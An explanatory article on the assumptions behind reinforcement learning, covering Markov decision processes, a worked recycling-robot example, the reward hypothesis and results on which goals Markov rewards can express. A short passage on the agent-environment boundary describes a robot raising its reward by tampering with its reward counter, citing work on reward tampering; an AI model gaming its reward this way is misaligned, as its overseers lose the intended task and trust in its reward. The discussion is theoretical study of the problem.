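# What reinforcement learning assumes about rewards and about the boundary between agent and environment

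## The standard model of agent and environment, and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the consequences of its own actions, without being shown the right answers. After each action, the situation changes and the system receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. Over many rounds, the system comes to favour the actions that bring in the most reward in the long run. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, and they train language models with a variant in which the reward comes from human feedback.

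The mathematics of reinforcement learning came largely from control engineering. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) credit Richard Bellman with popularizing the central equation in the 1950s, and Chris Watkins with the most influential work combining that mathematics with learning, in 1989. In the model they teach, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them, including whatever produces the reward. The model assumes that a goal can be expressed as a sum of numbers, that there is a boundary between agent and environment, and that the environment's rules stay fixed while the agent learns them.

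### States, policies and values

The formal version is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a rule for what comes next. At time step $t$ the agent sees the state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later the environment returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The rule is a table of probabilities,

$$p(s', r \mid s, a),$$

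which gives the chance of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The table is called "Markov" because its entries depend only on the current state and action, not on the full history of observations and actions. Sutton and Barto advise treating this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future. Suppose a robot's motor overheats after three long drives in a row. Battery level alone would then be an inadequate state, but battery level and the number of recent drives together might be enough.

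A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action in each state. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return adds them up, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

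Chance affects the return, so the quantity of interest is its average. The value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Values have a useful property that comes straight from the definition of the return: $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so the value of a state must equal the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. Written out, this is the Bellman equation:

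$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,].$$

For the best possible policy, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma v_*(s')\,].$$

Each state has one such equation and one unknown. For a finite MDP with $\gamma < 1$, the equations have exactly one solution, and any policy that picks a maximizing action in every state is optimal.

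### A can-collecting robot, worked by hand

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's third chapter, illustrates all of this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot can distinguish only two battery levels, high and low. On each step it can search for cans, or stay put and wait for someone to bring one. When the battery is low, it can also go back to its base and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and it receives a reward of −3.

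The book leaves most of the quantities as letters, so this example uses specific values. Searching with a high battery gives a reward of 2, and the battery stays high with probability 0.8. Searching with a low battery gives a reward of 2 and leaves the battery low with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is −3, and the robot is rescued and fully recharged. Waiting gives a reward of 1 and leaves the battery unchanged. Recharging gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

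Write $h$ and $l$ for the best values of the high and low states. The two equations, with the actions in the order search, wait, recharge, are

$$h = \max\{\,2 + 0.9(0.8h + 0.2l),\;\; 1 + 0.9h\,\}$$

$$l = \max\{\,-0.5 + 0.9(0.5h + 0.5l),\;\; 1 + 0.9l,\;\; 0.9h\,\}.$$

(The −0.5 is the average of a gain of 2 and a loss of 3.) The quickest way to solve the equations is to guess a policy and check it. If the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, then $l = 0.9h$. The first equation becomes $h = 2 + 0.72h + 0.162h$, so $h = 2/0.118 \approx 16.95$ and $l \approx 15.25$. We can then use these values to check the other actions. With a high battery, waiting is worth 16.25, which is less than 16.95. With a low battery, waiting is worth 14.73 and searching 13.99, both less than 15.25. No alternative does better, so these values satisfy the equations, and since the equations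 have only one solution, the guessed policy is the best one.

With two choices in one state and three in the other there are only six fixed policies, few enough to list with their values.

| When high | When low | Value of high | Value of low |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | recharge | 16.95 | 15.25 |
| search | search | 13.84 | 10.41 |
| search | wait | 13.57 | 10.00 |
| wait | wait | 10.00 | 10.00 |
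| wait | recharge | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| wait | search | 10.00 | 7.27 |

Recharging is the best action even though it earns no immediate reward, because it returns the robot to a state where searching is safe. Repeating the algebra with the discount factor $\gamma$ left as a variable shows that recharging beats waiting only when $\gamma$ is above 5/9, about 0.56. Below that, a robot with a low battery does best to wait in the corridor forever. The discount factor is therefore part of the definition of the robot's goal, though it can look like just a way to keep an infinite sum finite. The zero point of the rewards doesn't matter here, because adding 1 to every reward raises both state values by 10 under every policy and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

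The discussion so far assumed that the probabilities are known, but a learning agent usually doesn't know them. It can still estimate a state's value, for instance by averaging the returns that followed each visit to that state. Under a fixed policy, this average converges to the state's value as the number of visits grows. Even when the rules are fully known, an exact solution is usually infeasible to compute, so practical methods approximate it. Backgammon, for example, has about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its equations would take thousands of years on a fast computer.

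### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, the agent in the robot example is only the software that chooses between searching, waiting and recharging. The robot's wheels, gripper, can sensors and battery are all part of the environment. The agent influences the battery's charge, since searching drains it and docking restores it, but it cannot simply set the charge to high. Similarly, an animal's muscles and skeleton are outside the agent.

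The boundary between agent and environment marks what the agent controls, not what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, as people do with a Rubik's cube. The boundary also has no single correct position. One robot can contain several agents, with a high-level agent's decisions forming part of the state that a lower-level agent sees. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the reader must decide whether to define a driver's actions at the pedals and steering wheel, at the tyres, in the muscles, or in the choice of destination. According to the chapter, choosing a task's states, actions and rewards determines the boundary in practice.

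Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent, even though something inside the robot's casing, such as a counter attached to the bin, presumably performs it. Their reason is that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a choice about how to model the robot, and it does not physically prevent the robot from tampering with the counter. If the gripper can reach the counter's switch, the agent has a new way to raise its reward, even though the diagram is unchanged.

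### What the model takes for granted

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) list five assumptions behind modelling anything as an MDP. Time comes in steps, with a well-defined state and action at each. The agent can freely choose its actions. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The transition probabilities do not change over time. The designer can attach rewards to states so that maximizing the reward amounts to completing the task. Everitt and colleagues consider the first four a fair match for ordinary intuitions about agents and the universe, and they challenge the fifth. The textbook setup adds a few more assumptions, and all of them can be grouped by whether they concern the reward, the agent or the dynamics.

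The reward carries the most.

- It is a *scalar*, a single number. Cans and rescues therefore share a currency, and whoever writes −3 has decided that one rescue is exactly as bad as three cans are good.
- It is *Markov*: it looks at the latest state and action and ignores the history before them. A bonus for visiting the two floors of the office alternately would need the last floor visited to be part of the state.
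- It is *summable*. A can missed now is fully made up for by enough cans later, at the rate the discount factor sets.
- The agent *observes* it, on every step.
- It is *fixed*. The same can earns the same reward next year.
- It lies *beyond the agent's reach*, in the sense of the boundary rule.

All six depend on the assumption that the reward number is the right one. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would match the designer's task, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A standard MDP has only one reward function, so the two are the same by construction. Outside the model, they can differ simply because the reward is poorly designed. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In one of their exercises, a robot in a maze earns +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise,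 with no discounting, and shows no improvement. Escaping after ten steps gives the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so the reward doesn't reflect the designer's wish for speed.

The assumptions about the agent are harder to see because the model specifies so little about it. The agent *chooses freely*; nothing in the table $p$ constrains or predicts its choice. The environment *receives the action that the agent chose*. The transition probabilities can account for a slipping gripper, but the action they start from is always the one the agent chose. The agent *meets the world only through its channels*, with states and rewards coming in and actions going out. No event in the office can overheat its processor or rewrite its memory. The agent also *persists*. The worst thing that can happen to the recycling robot is a flat battery, which gives a reward of −3, after which the robot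 reappears fully charged with its policy intact. The agent also persists through tasks that end, such as a game of chess. The run enters a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever, and the next run begins independently of how the last one finished.

The model also assumes that the dynamics are *stationary*, so the probability of 0.8 stays at 0.8 on every step. Everitt and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the laws of physics are usually taken to be uniform over time, and that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state can be the state of the entire universe. This defence works, but no agent could observe such a state. The state would also include the agent's own hardware and the reward counter, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that interacts with the world only through its channels. With a small state like "high" or "low", stationarity is an empirical claim, and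 often a false one. As the battery in the worked example ages, the chance that a search leaves it high can fall far below 0.8 without changing the best policy. But once that chance drops below one in nine, a robot with a low battery does better to wait than to recharge.

Stationarity also allows learning to end. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and doesn't change over time. Once the robot has found "search when high, recharge when low", learning more wouldn't help it collect more cans. But if the environment keeps changing, the agent has to keep learning. A robot that had stopped learning would keep returning to base to recharge even after its battery had worn out and recharging was no longer worthwhile.

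### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis contains most of the assumptions about reward. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximizing the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal, the reward. This is a bold claim because it covers all goals, including those that don't fit as obviously as many do.

It is a little unclear who first stated the hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues attribute it to Richard Sutton and cite a 2004 text of his. Their slides for the same work put both Sutton's and Michael Littman's names under the statement. In the notes to their textbook, Sutton and Barto say that Littman suggested it, in a personal communication. Most likely, the idea came up between Sutton and Littman, and Sutton's written statement became the one to cite.

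*Finite Markov Decision Processes* supports the hypothesis with examples. A walking robot earns reward in proportion to its forward motion, a robot in a maze loses a point for every step before it gets out, and a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These examples show that rewards can express many kinds of goals, but not that they can express every goal, and the chapter acknowledges that the framework may be unable to represent every decision-learning problem usefully. Later work tested the hypothesis formally, identifying small tasks that no Markov reward can express and exact conditions under which a suitable reward exists.

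### Three dogmas

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that habits of this kind have shaped what researchers in the field think there is to study. Its title is an homage to the philosopher W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". All three authors support the field and want reinforcement learning to become the general science of intelligent agents.

Abel and colleagues use the term "environment spotlight" for the tendency to model environments in detail and agents hardly at all. They point out that any researcher in the field can name a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or one of its relatives, but nobody has a ready answer when asked for a standard model of an agent. A particular learning algorithm doesn't qualify, because it is only one example of what might run inside an agent. In the recycling robot example, the table of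 probabilities completely specifies the battery but not how much the agent can remember or how fast it can compute. They want agents modelled with the same care as environments. In the abstract they urge the field to shed the dogma of the environment spotlight entirely, but in the body of the paper they ask only for balance between agent and environment, which is easier to defend.

The second dogma they criticize is that learning means finding a solution, so the agent searches until it finds a good enough policy and then stops. They trace this view to the MDP itself, because people tend to look for an optimal policy when the model guarantees that one exists. They propose treating learning as adaptation that never finishes, and acknowledge that work on lifelong and continual learning already did so. In support, they quote a passage, cited to the 2018 textbook, saying that an agent tries to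 increase its reward without ever having to reach a maximum. Hadi, in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, reports that when Abel presented the paper to a journal club in March 2026, a participant noticed that the passage appears in a 2015 draft but not in the published edition. The argument doesn't depend on the quotation, and Hadi's own complaint is weightier: "adaptation" still lacks a definition, since it is unclear what the agent adapts to, over what stretch of time, and whether the adaptation is in its behaviour or its internal representations.

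The third dogma is the reward hypothesis, though Abel and colleagues write that it is "not deserving of the title." It began as an explicit hypothesis, meant to organize thinking about goals, and it led to much of the field's most successful work. They worry that researchers now treat it as a premise and no longer discuss it, much as computer scientists treat the Church–Turing thesis (the claim that Turing machines capture everything one can mean by computation). In their view, researchers can keep the hypothesis but should know what they commit themselves to when they write down a reward function, and should stay open to other ways of stating a goal, such as constraints, attitudes to risk, or formulas in a logical language.

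At the same journal club, Michael DeWeese defended plain reward. He argued that brains do seem to have a common currency, roughly dopamine, that covers things as different as eating an apple and walking on a beach. When people appear to violate the logic of a single scale, he said, the reason may be that their limited brains take shortcuts. This is a reasonable hypothesis about brains, but it doesn't establish that a designer with a goal for a machine can always find a reward function that expresses it.

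## A two-state task that no reward function can express

A designer can have a clear goal that no reward function expresses. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with only two states and two actions. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, does whatever earns him the most reward. Alice can steer Bob only by writing a reward function, and in this example none that she could write would get him to do her task.

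### Three meanings of "task"

The answer depends on what a task is. Researchers often equate a task with its best policy, but this leaves out how bad the alternatives are. Take a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't rank standing still forever against walking into the fire, and Alice may well care about the difference. Abel and colleagues therefore consider three richer kinds of task:

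- *A set of acceptable policies.* Alice looks at the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and marks some of them as acceptable.
- *An ordering of policies.* Alice ranks some policies above others and can stay silent about the rest.
- *An ordering of trajectories.* Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty.

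A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the optimal value from the start state. A looser standard lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. A reward function expresses an ordering of policies if their values match Alice's ranking, and an ordering of trajectories if their returns do. In every case the reward function is Markov, meaning that it can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

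### The example and the proof

The states are left and right, and the actions are *a* and *b*. Bob starts on the left and switches sides at every step, whichever action he takes. He has four deterministic policies, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, where the first letter is his action on the left and the second is his action on the right. Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state but doesn't care which action he takes in which state, so she accepts *ab* and *ba* and rejects *aa* and *bb*.

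With a discount factor of 0.9, Bob's visits to the left have a total weight of $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots \approx 5.26$, and his visits to the right have a total weight of 4.74. Alice could try two plausible reward functions.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value if *b* always earns 1 | Value if *a* on the left and *b* on the right earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | no | 0 | 5.26 |
| *ab* | yes | 4.74 | 10 |
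| *ba* | yes | 5.26 | 0 |
| *bb* | no | 10 | 4.74 |

Rewarding *b* everywhere makes an unacceptable policy the best. Rewarding the pattern *ab* makes that policy the best, but it makes *ba*, which Alice likes just as much, the worst. In both columns, the values of the two acceptable policies add up to 10, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones.

The two sums are equal for every reward function. Let $d_L$ and $d_R$ be the total discounted weights of the visits to the left and the right. These are the same for all four policies, because Bob's actions don't affect where he goes. The value of a policy that takes $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right is

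$$V(xy) = d_L R(L, x) + d_R R(R, y).$$

Adding the values of the acceptable policies gives

$$V(ab) + V(ba) = d_L[R(L,a) + R(L,b)] + d_R[R(R,a) + R(R,b)] = V(aa) + V(bb).$$

If *ab* and *ba* were both strictly better than *aa* and *bb*, the sum on the left would be larger than the sum on the right. So no Markov reward function can express the task, even under the looser standard. The same addition, applied to the returns of two-step runs, shows that none can express the trajectory version either. The policy-ordering version also fails, because a set of acceptable policies is an ordering with two ranks.

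Abel and colleagues state that changing the transitions or the discount factor doesn't make the task expressible either. A different argument works for transitions that depend on the action. Suppose *ab* and *ba* are both optimal. If one of them never visits the right state, then switching its action there doesn't change its value, so an unacceptable policy is also optimal. If both visit the right state, then *a* and *b* must each be a best action in each state, so all four policies are optimal.

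Now suppose Alice rejects only *bb*. Again, no reward function meets the strict standard, because if the other three policies have equal values, the equation implies that *bb* has the same value. But a reward of 1 for every *a* meets the looser standard. The values are then 10 for *aa*, 5.26 for *ab*, 4.74 for *ba* and 0 for *bb*, so each acceptable policy beats the unacceptable one. Whether a suitable reward function exists can therefore depend on whether Alice requires all acceptable policies to have exactly the same value.

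Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted weights of its state-action pairs. A scalar reward with a pass mark divides this space with a plane, so it can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies only if the regions the two groups span don't overlap. Here the four policies are the corners of a parallelogram, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners. The diagonals cross, so the regions overlap and no scalar reward can separate the two groups. Miura instead uses two reward signals with a minimum for each, which together require the total discounted weight of *b* to lie between 2 and 8. The acceptable policies pass, with totals of 4.74 and 5.26, and the unacceptable ones fail, with totals of 0 and 10. However, a policy that flips a coin on every step has a total of 5 and also passes,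 although Alice didn't ask for it.

### Unreachable states and grids

Abel and colleagues describe a different two-state environment with a task that no reward function can express, but the reason is less interesting. Bob never reaches the right-hand state, and Alice accepts only *ba*. Since *bb* differs from *ba* only in that state, the two have the same value under any reward function. Alice could drop this demand without changing what Bob does. By contrast, anyone who watches Bob for two steps can tell whether he is acting differently in each state. Bowling and colleagues make the same distinction. Their account of goals excludes preferences between policies that produce identical histories, whereas the task of acting differently in each state violates one of the axioms they prove necessary for a Markov reward.

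Larger versions of the problem look like tasks people might want done. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is Bob's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general result that explains why no reward function can single them out. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward only if each state has a list of allowed actions and the set consists of every policy that follows those lists. So any reward that makes "always up" and "always left" both optimal also makes it optimal to go up in some cells and left in others.

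In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that. A reward function that makes both routes optimal also makes it optimal to step clockwise out of a corner, step back, and repeat this forever.

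### Finding a reward function when one exists

Many tasks do have a suitable reward function, and Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one or determines that none exists. It works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, and Alice can compute the weights from the transition probabilities before she chooses any rewards. The requirement that *ab* beat *bb* is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to constraints of this kind, can search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

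The program requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and every other policy to have a value lower by at least a margin $\varepsilon$. It then maximizes $\varepsilon$. If the maximum is positive, the rewards it found express the task. In the two-state example, the constraints are $V(ab) = V(ba)$, $V(aa) + \varepsilon \le V(ab)$ and $V(bb) + \varepsilon \le V(ab)$. Adding the two inequalities gives $V(aa) + V(bb) + 2\varepsilon \le 2V(ab)$. Since $V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba) = 2V(ab)$, this reduces to $2\varepsilon \le 0$, so the margin cannot be positive.

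The obvious difficulty is the number of competitors. With 20 states and 3 actions there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. The algorithm avoids listing them by comparing the acceptable policies only with their "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Each acceptable policy has at most 40 such neighbours in this example. (The paper's proof bounds the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, which leaves out the number of states, but the corrected bound is still polynomial.)

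Checking the fringe is enough because of the standard fact that you can turn any policy in an MDP into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its value. Suppose every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy. A path of such changes that starts at an acceptable policy can't leave the set of acceptable policies, because its first step out would land on the fringe and lower the value. So the set contains an optimal policy. A path that starts at an unacceptable policy must then enter the set through the fringe, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy and therefore worse than every acceptable one.

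Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the whole procedure takes time polynomial in the length of Alice's description. However, a full ranking of policies can itself be exponentially long. The polynomial bound also requires that rewards can take any real value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem with only finitely many possible rewards is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm.

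If Bob might end up in any of several environments, Alice can use the same method by putting the constraints from all of them into one program. But that program may have no solution even if each environment's own program has one. In the paper's example, Bob starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and Alice wants him to take action *a* in state 1 and action *b* in state 2. In one environment, *a* keeps Bob in his current state and *b* moves him to the other, so good behaviour always ends in state 1, and Alice should reward being there. In the other environment the effects are reversed, so good behaviour always ends in state 2. No reward that depends only on Bob's state can favour good behaviour in both environments.

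Alice can express this task if rewards may depend on actions, by giving a reward of 1 for taking *a* in state 1 or *b* in state 2. Abel and colleagues' conclusion that she must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit is therefore too strong for this example. Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, though they suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on actions. The action-based reward function just lists the right actions, so Alice has to know them already. Bowling and colleagues make a related complaint about defining goals as policies, which leaves the agent little to work out beyond carrying out the policy it was given.

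### How often tasks fail

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks to see whether inexpressible ones are rare. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each. The standard environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and they varied six features of the environment or the task one at a time. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function. Clearly more tasks were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them differed more from each other. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

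The effect of differences between acceptable policies matches the theory. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies. If every policy visits every state, two acceptable policies can't be the only optimal ones unless they differ in exactly one state, and only 8 of the other 80 policies differ from a given policy in this way. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside hand-made examples. It is weak evidence about how often real designers would encounter one, because it used random sets of acceptable policies, and the policies a real designer accepts usually have something in common.

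A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward function designed by the algorithm. It used a well-known textbook grid, four cells by three, with a wall, a goal and a fire. On each step, the agent had a 0.35 probability of slipping, which moved it at right angles to its intended direction. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose an action at right angles to the safe route and waited for a slip to carry it forward. The agent trained for 250 episodes of ten steps with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error.

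Over 50 runs, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy from the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from the acceptable ones. The usual reward favours a less cautious route, but it isn't worse in general. The fast learning is unsurprising, because the designer of the reward already knew the acceptable policies and built that knowledge into it.

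### Adding the previous action to the state

The two-state task becomes expressible if the state includes Bob's previous action. Alice can then give a reward of 1 whenever his action differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise, including on the first step. Since Bob changes sides on every step, *ab* and *ba* both alternate their actions and get a return of 9, while *aa* and *bb* get 0. The larger state also allows new policies, but any that is optimal from the start behaves like *ab* or *ba*. (If Bob could stay on one side for two steps in a row, the state would also need his previous position, so that Alice could reward him for repeating his action when he stays and changing it when he switches sides.) The grid task can be expressed in the same way, by adding Bob's last direction to the state and rewarding him for repeating it.

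Bowling and colleagues credit a repair of this kind to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), who resolve the example in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* with a simple procedure for constructing states. The repair changes the modeller's choice of what counts as state, but not Alice's wishes or the world's behaviour. So "no reward function exists" always means "none exists for this choice of state". In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues accordingly suggest using their algorithm to detect when a state representation may be too limited for a task.

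Adding a record of the last ten actions, with two actions to choose from each time, multiplies the number of states by 1,024, and Bob has to learn what to do in each of them. This growth is one reason Abel and colleagues restricted their study to Markov rewards. Someone also has to decide whether the record belongs to the environment or to Bob, and moving that boundary can change the value function he learns.

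Often a task needs only a small part of the history. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives an older algorithm that converts a decision process with a history-dependent reward into an equivalent MDP. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) proposes writing the reward function as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and outputs rewards along the way. For Alice's task, the machine only has to record whether the last action was *a* or *b*. An agent that sees both the machine's state and the environment's can use ordinary reinforcement learning, and it can learn faster by exploiting the machine's structure. Reward machines can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but they can't keep an unlimited count because their number of states is fixed. The original machines also can't represent a reward that varies by chance, because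 they output fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses this second limitation.

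## Which goals a reward function can represent

The two-state task shows that some goals have no Markov reward function. In 2023 Bowling and colleagues determined which goals do. They listed five conditions on a person's preferences and proved that a Markov reward function exists exactly when the preferences meet all five.

### Goals as preferences over histories

In this setting Alice ranks histories, which are finite sequences of transitions. A transition is one observation and the action the agent takes in response. Because chance affects what happens, Alice compares probability distributions over histories, called lotteries. She might compare a sure delivery of three cans with a coin toss between five cans and none.

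Alice's goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the lotteries an agent can bring about. A policy running in an environment produces a lottery over histories of each length $n$. Alice prefers one policy to another if, for every $n$ from some point onwards, she prefers the first policy's lottery.

The "cumulative sum" in the reward hypothesis also needs a definition. Bowling and colleagues give each transition $t$ its own reward $r(t)$ and its own discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. This covers several standard settings. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a discount of 1 everywhere gives total or average reward, and a discount of 0 on a final transition ends an episode. With these definitions, the hypothesis is that for every ranking of lotteries, some $r$ and $\gamma$ rank the policies in the same way.

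### Four axioms that give a utility

The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose the office robot might deliver three cans, deliver one can, or need to be rescued.

- *Completeness*: Alice can compare any two lotteries. She prefers one of them or finds them equally good. She may not shrug when someone asks her to weigh a late delivery against a scratched door.
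- *Transitivity*: if she prefers three cans to one, and one can to a rescue, she prefers three cans to a rescue.
- *Independence*: if she prefers three cans to one, she also prefers a coin toss between three cans and a rescue to a coin toss between one can and a rescue. The shared chance of a rescue makes no difference.
- *Continuity*: there is a break-even gamble. At some probability, a chance of three cans with a rescue otherwise is exactly as good to her as one can for sure. If a can counts as +1 and a rescue as −3, the probability is two in three.

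Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that Alice's preferences meet these conditions exactly when some utility function $u$ assigns each history a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

A utility function already yields rewards. Let the reward for a transition $t$ after a history $h$ be the utility it adds:

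$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by $t$. When these rewards are added up along a run, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is the utility of the whole run minus that of the empty history. So any goal that meets the four axioms is a sum of rewards, but each reward may depend on everything that came before.

Suppose Alice wants exactly one can, so a run has utility 1 if it contains one can and 0 otherwise. The reward is then +1 for the first can, −1 for the second and 0 for every later one. Whoever computes the reward has to remember the earlier cans. In general, computing the reward requires remembering the entire history, which no bounded agent or observer can do.

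### The fifth axiom

Getting a Markov reward takes one more condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns how strongly Alice prefers one future to another, and lotteries can express strength without mentioning utility. Suppose she prefers $A$ to $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as she prefers $C$ to $D$. In terms of utility,

$$u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,[u(C) - u(D)].$$

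Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $1 + \alpha$ gives

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}u(A) + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}u(D) = \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}u(B) + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}u(C).$$

The weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery, and the equation means that Alice is indifferent between the two lotteries.

The axiom applies this to two futures $A$ and $B$ and the same futures with a transition $t$ placed in front. For every $A$, $B$ and $t$, Alice must be indifferent (written $\sim$) between two lotteries:

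$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

Putting $t$ first multiplies the difference in value between any two futures by the same factor, $\gamma(t)$. If the factor is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses between $A$ and $B$, and Alice doesn't mind which of the two futures $t$ delays.

The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when they have a utility function with $u = 0$ for the empty history and

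$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

For the proof, let $u$ be the utility function supplied by the first four axioms, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the one-step history $t$. Applying the fifth axiom with $A = h$ and $B$ the empty history, then multiplying through by $1 + \gamma(t)$, gives the equation above, because the empty history has zero utility. Conversely, if the equation holds, then $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)u(h)$ equals $r(t)$ for every $h$. Equating this expression for two histories and rearranging gives the fifth axiom.

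Applying the equation repeatedly to a run of three transitions gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$, a discounted sum in which each reward depends only on its own transition. The goal of exactly one can fails the test because Alice prefers a can to no can at the start, but prefers no can after she has one. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or erase a preference, but can't reverse it. The two-state task breaks the same axiom.

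Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the reward function from Alice's answers. It sorts single transitions and transitions repeated twice, then finds their utilities by searching for break-even gambles. It gets the discount by comparing the utility of one occurrence with that of two, since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)r(t)$. This doesn't work for a transition whose reward is 0. The number of operations grows slightly faster than the number of transitions, but Alice has to answer questions about precise gambles consistently.

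### Why the discount may have to vary

In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Silviu Pitis started from the same four axioms and added three more for preferences over state-policy pairs. According to Bowling and colleagues, he argued that a fixed discount can't capture every preference that people might consider rational, and that the discount should depend on the state and action.

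Suppose, for example, that each can is worth half as much to Alice as the one before, so runs with one, two and three cans have utilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Placing a can at the start of a run halves the difference in utility between any two continuations, while an empty step leaves it unchanged. The theorem's equation therefore holds with a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5 for a can, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 1 for an empty step. No constant discount works, because Alice's choices between lotteries determine both discounts, and changing the rewards can't make them equal.

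*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a simpler condition called memorylessness, under which Alice prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when she prefers $t \cdot A$ to $t \cdot B$. The paper shows that memoryless preferences lead to a utility with a reward for each transition and a factor that multiplies the future return. A stronger condition makes the utility a sum of rewards, and a still stronger one makes it the difference in some function of the states.

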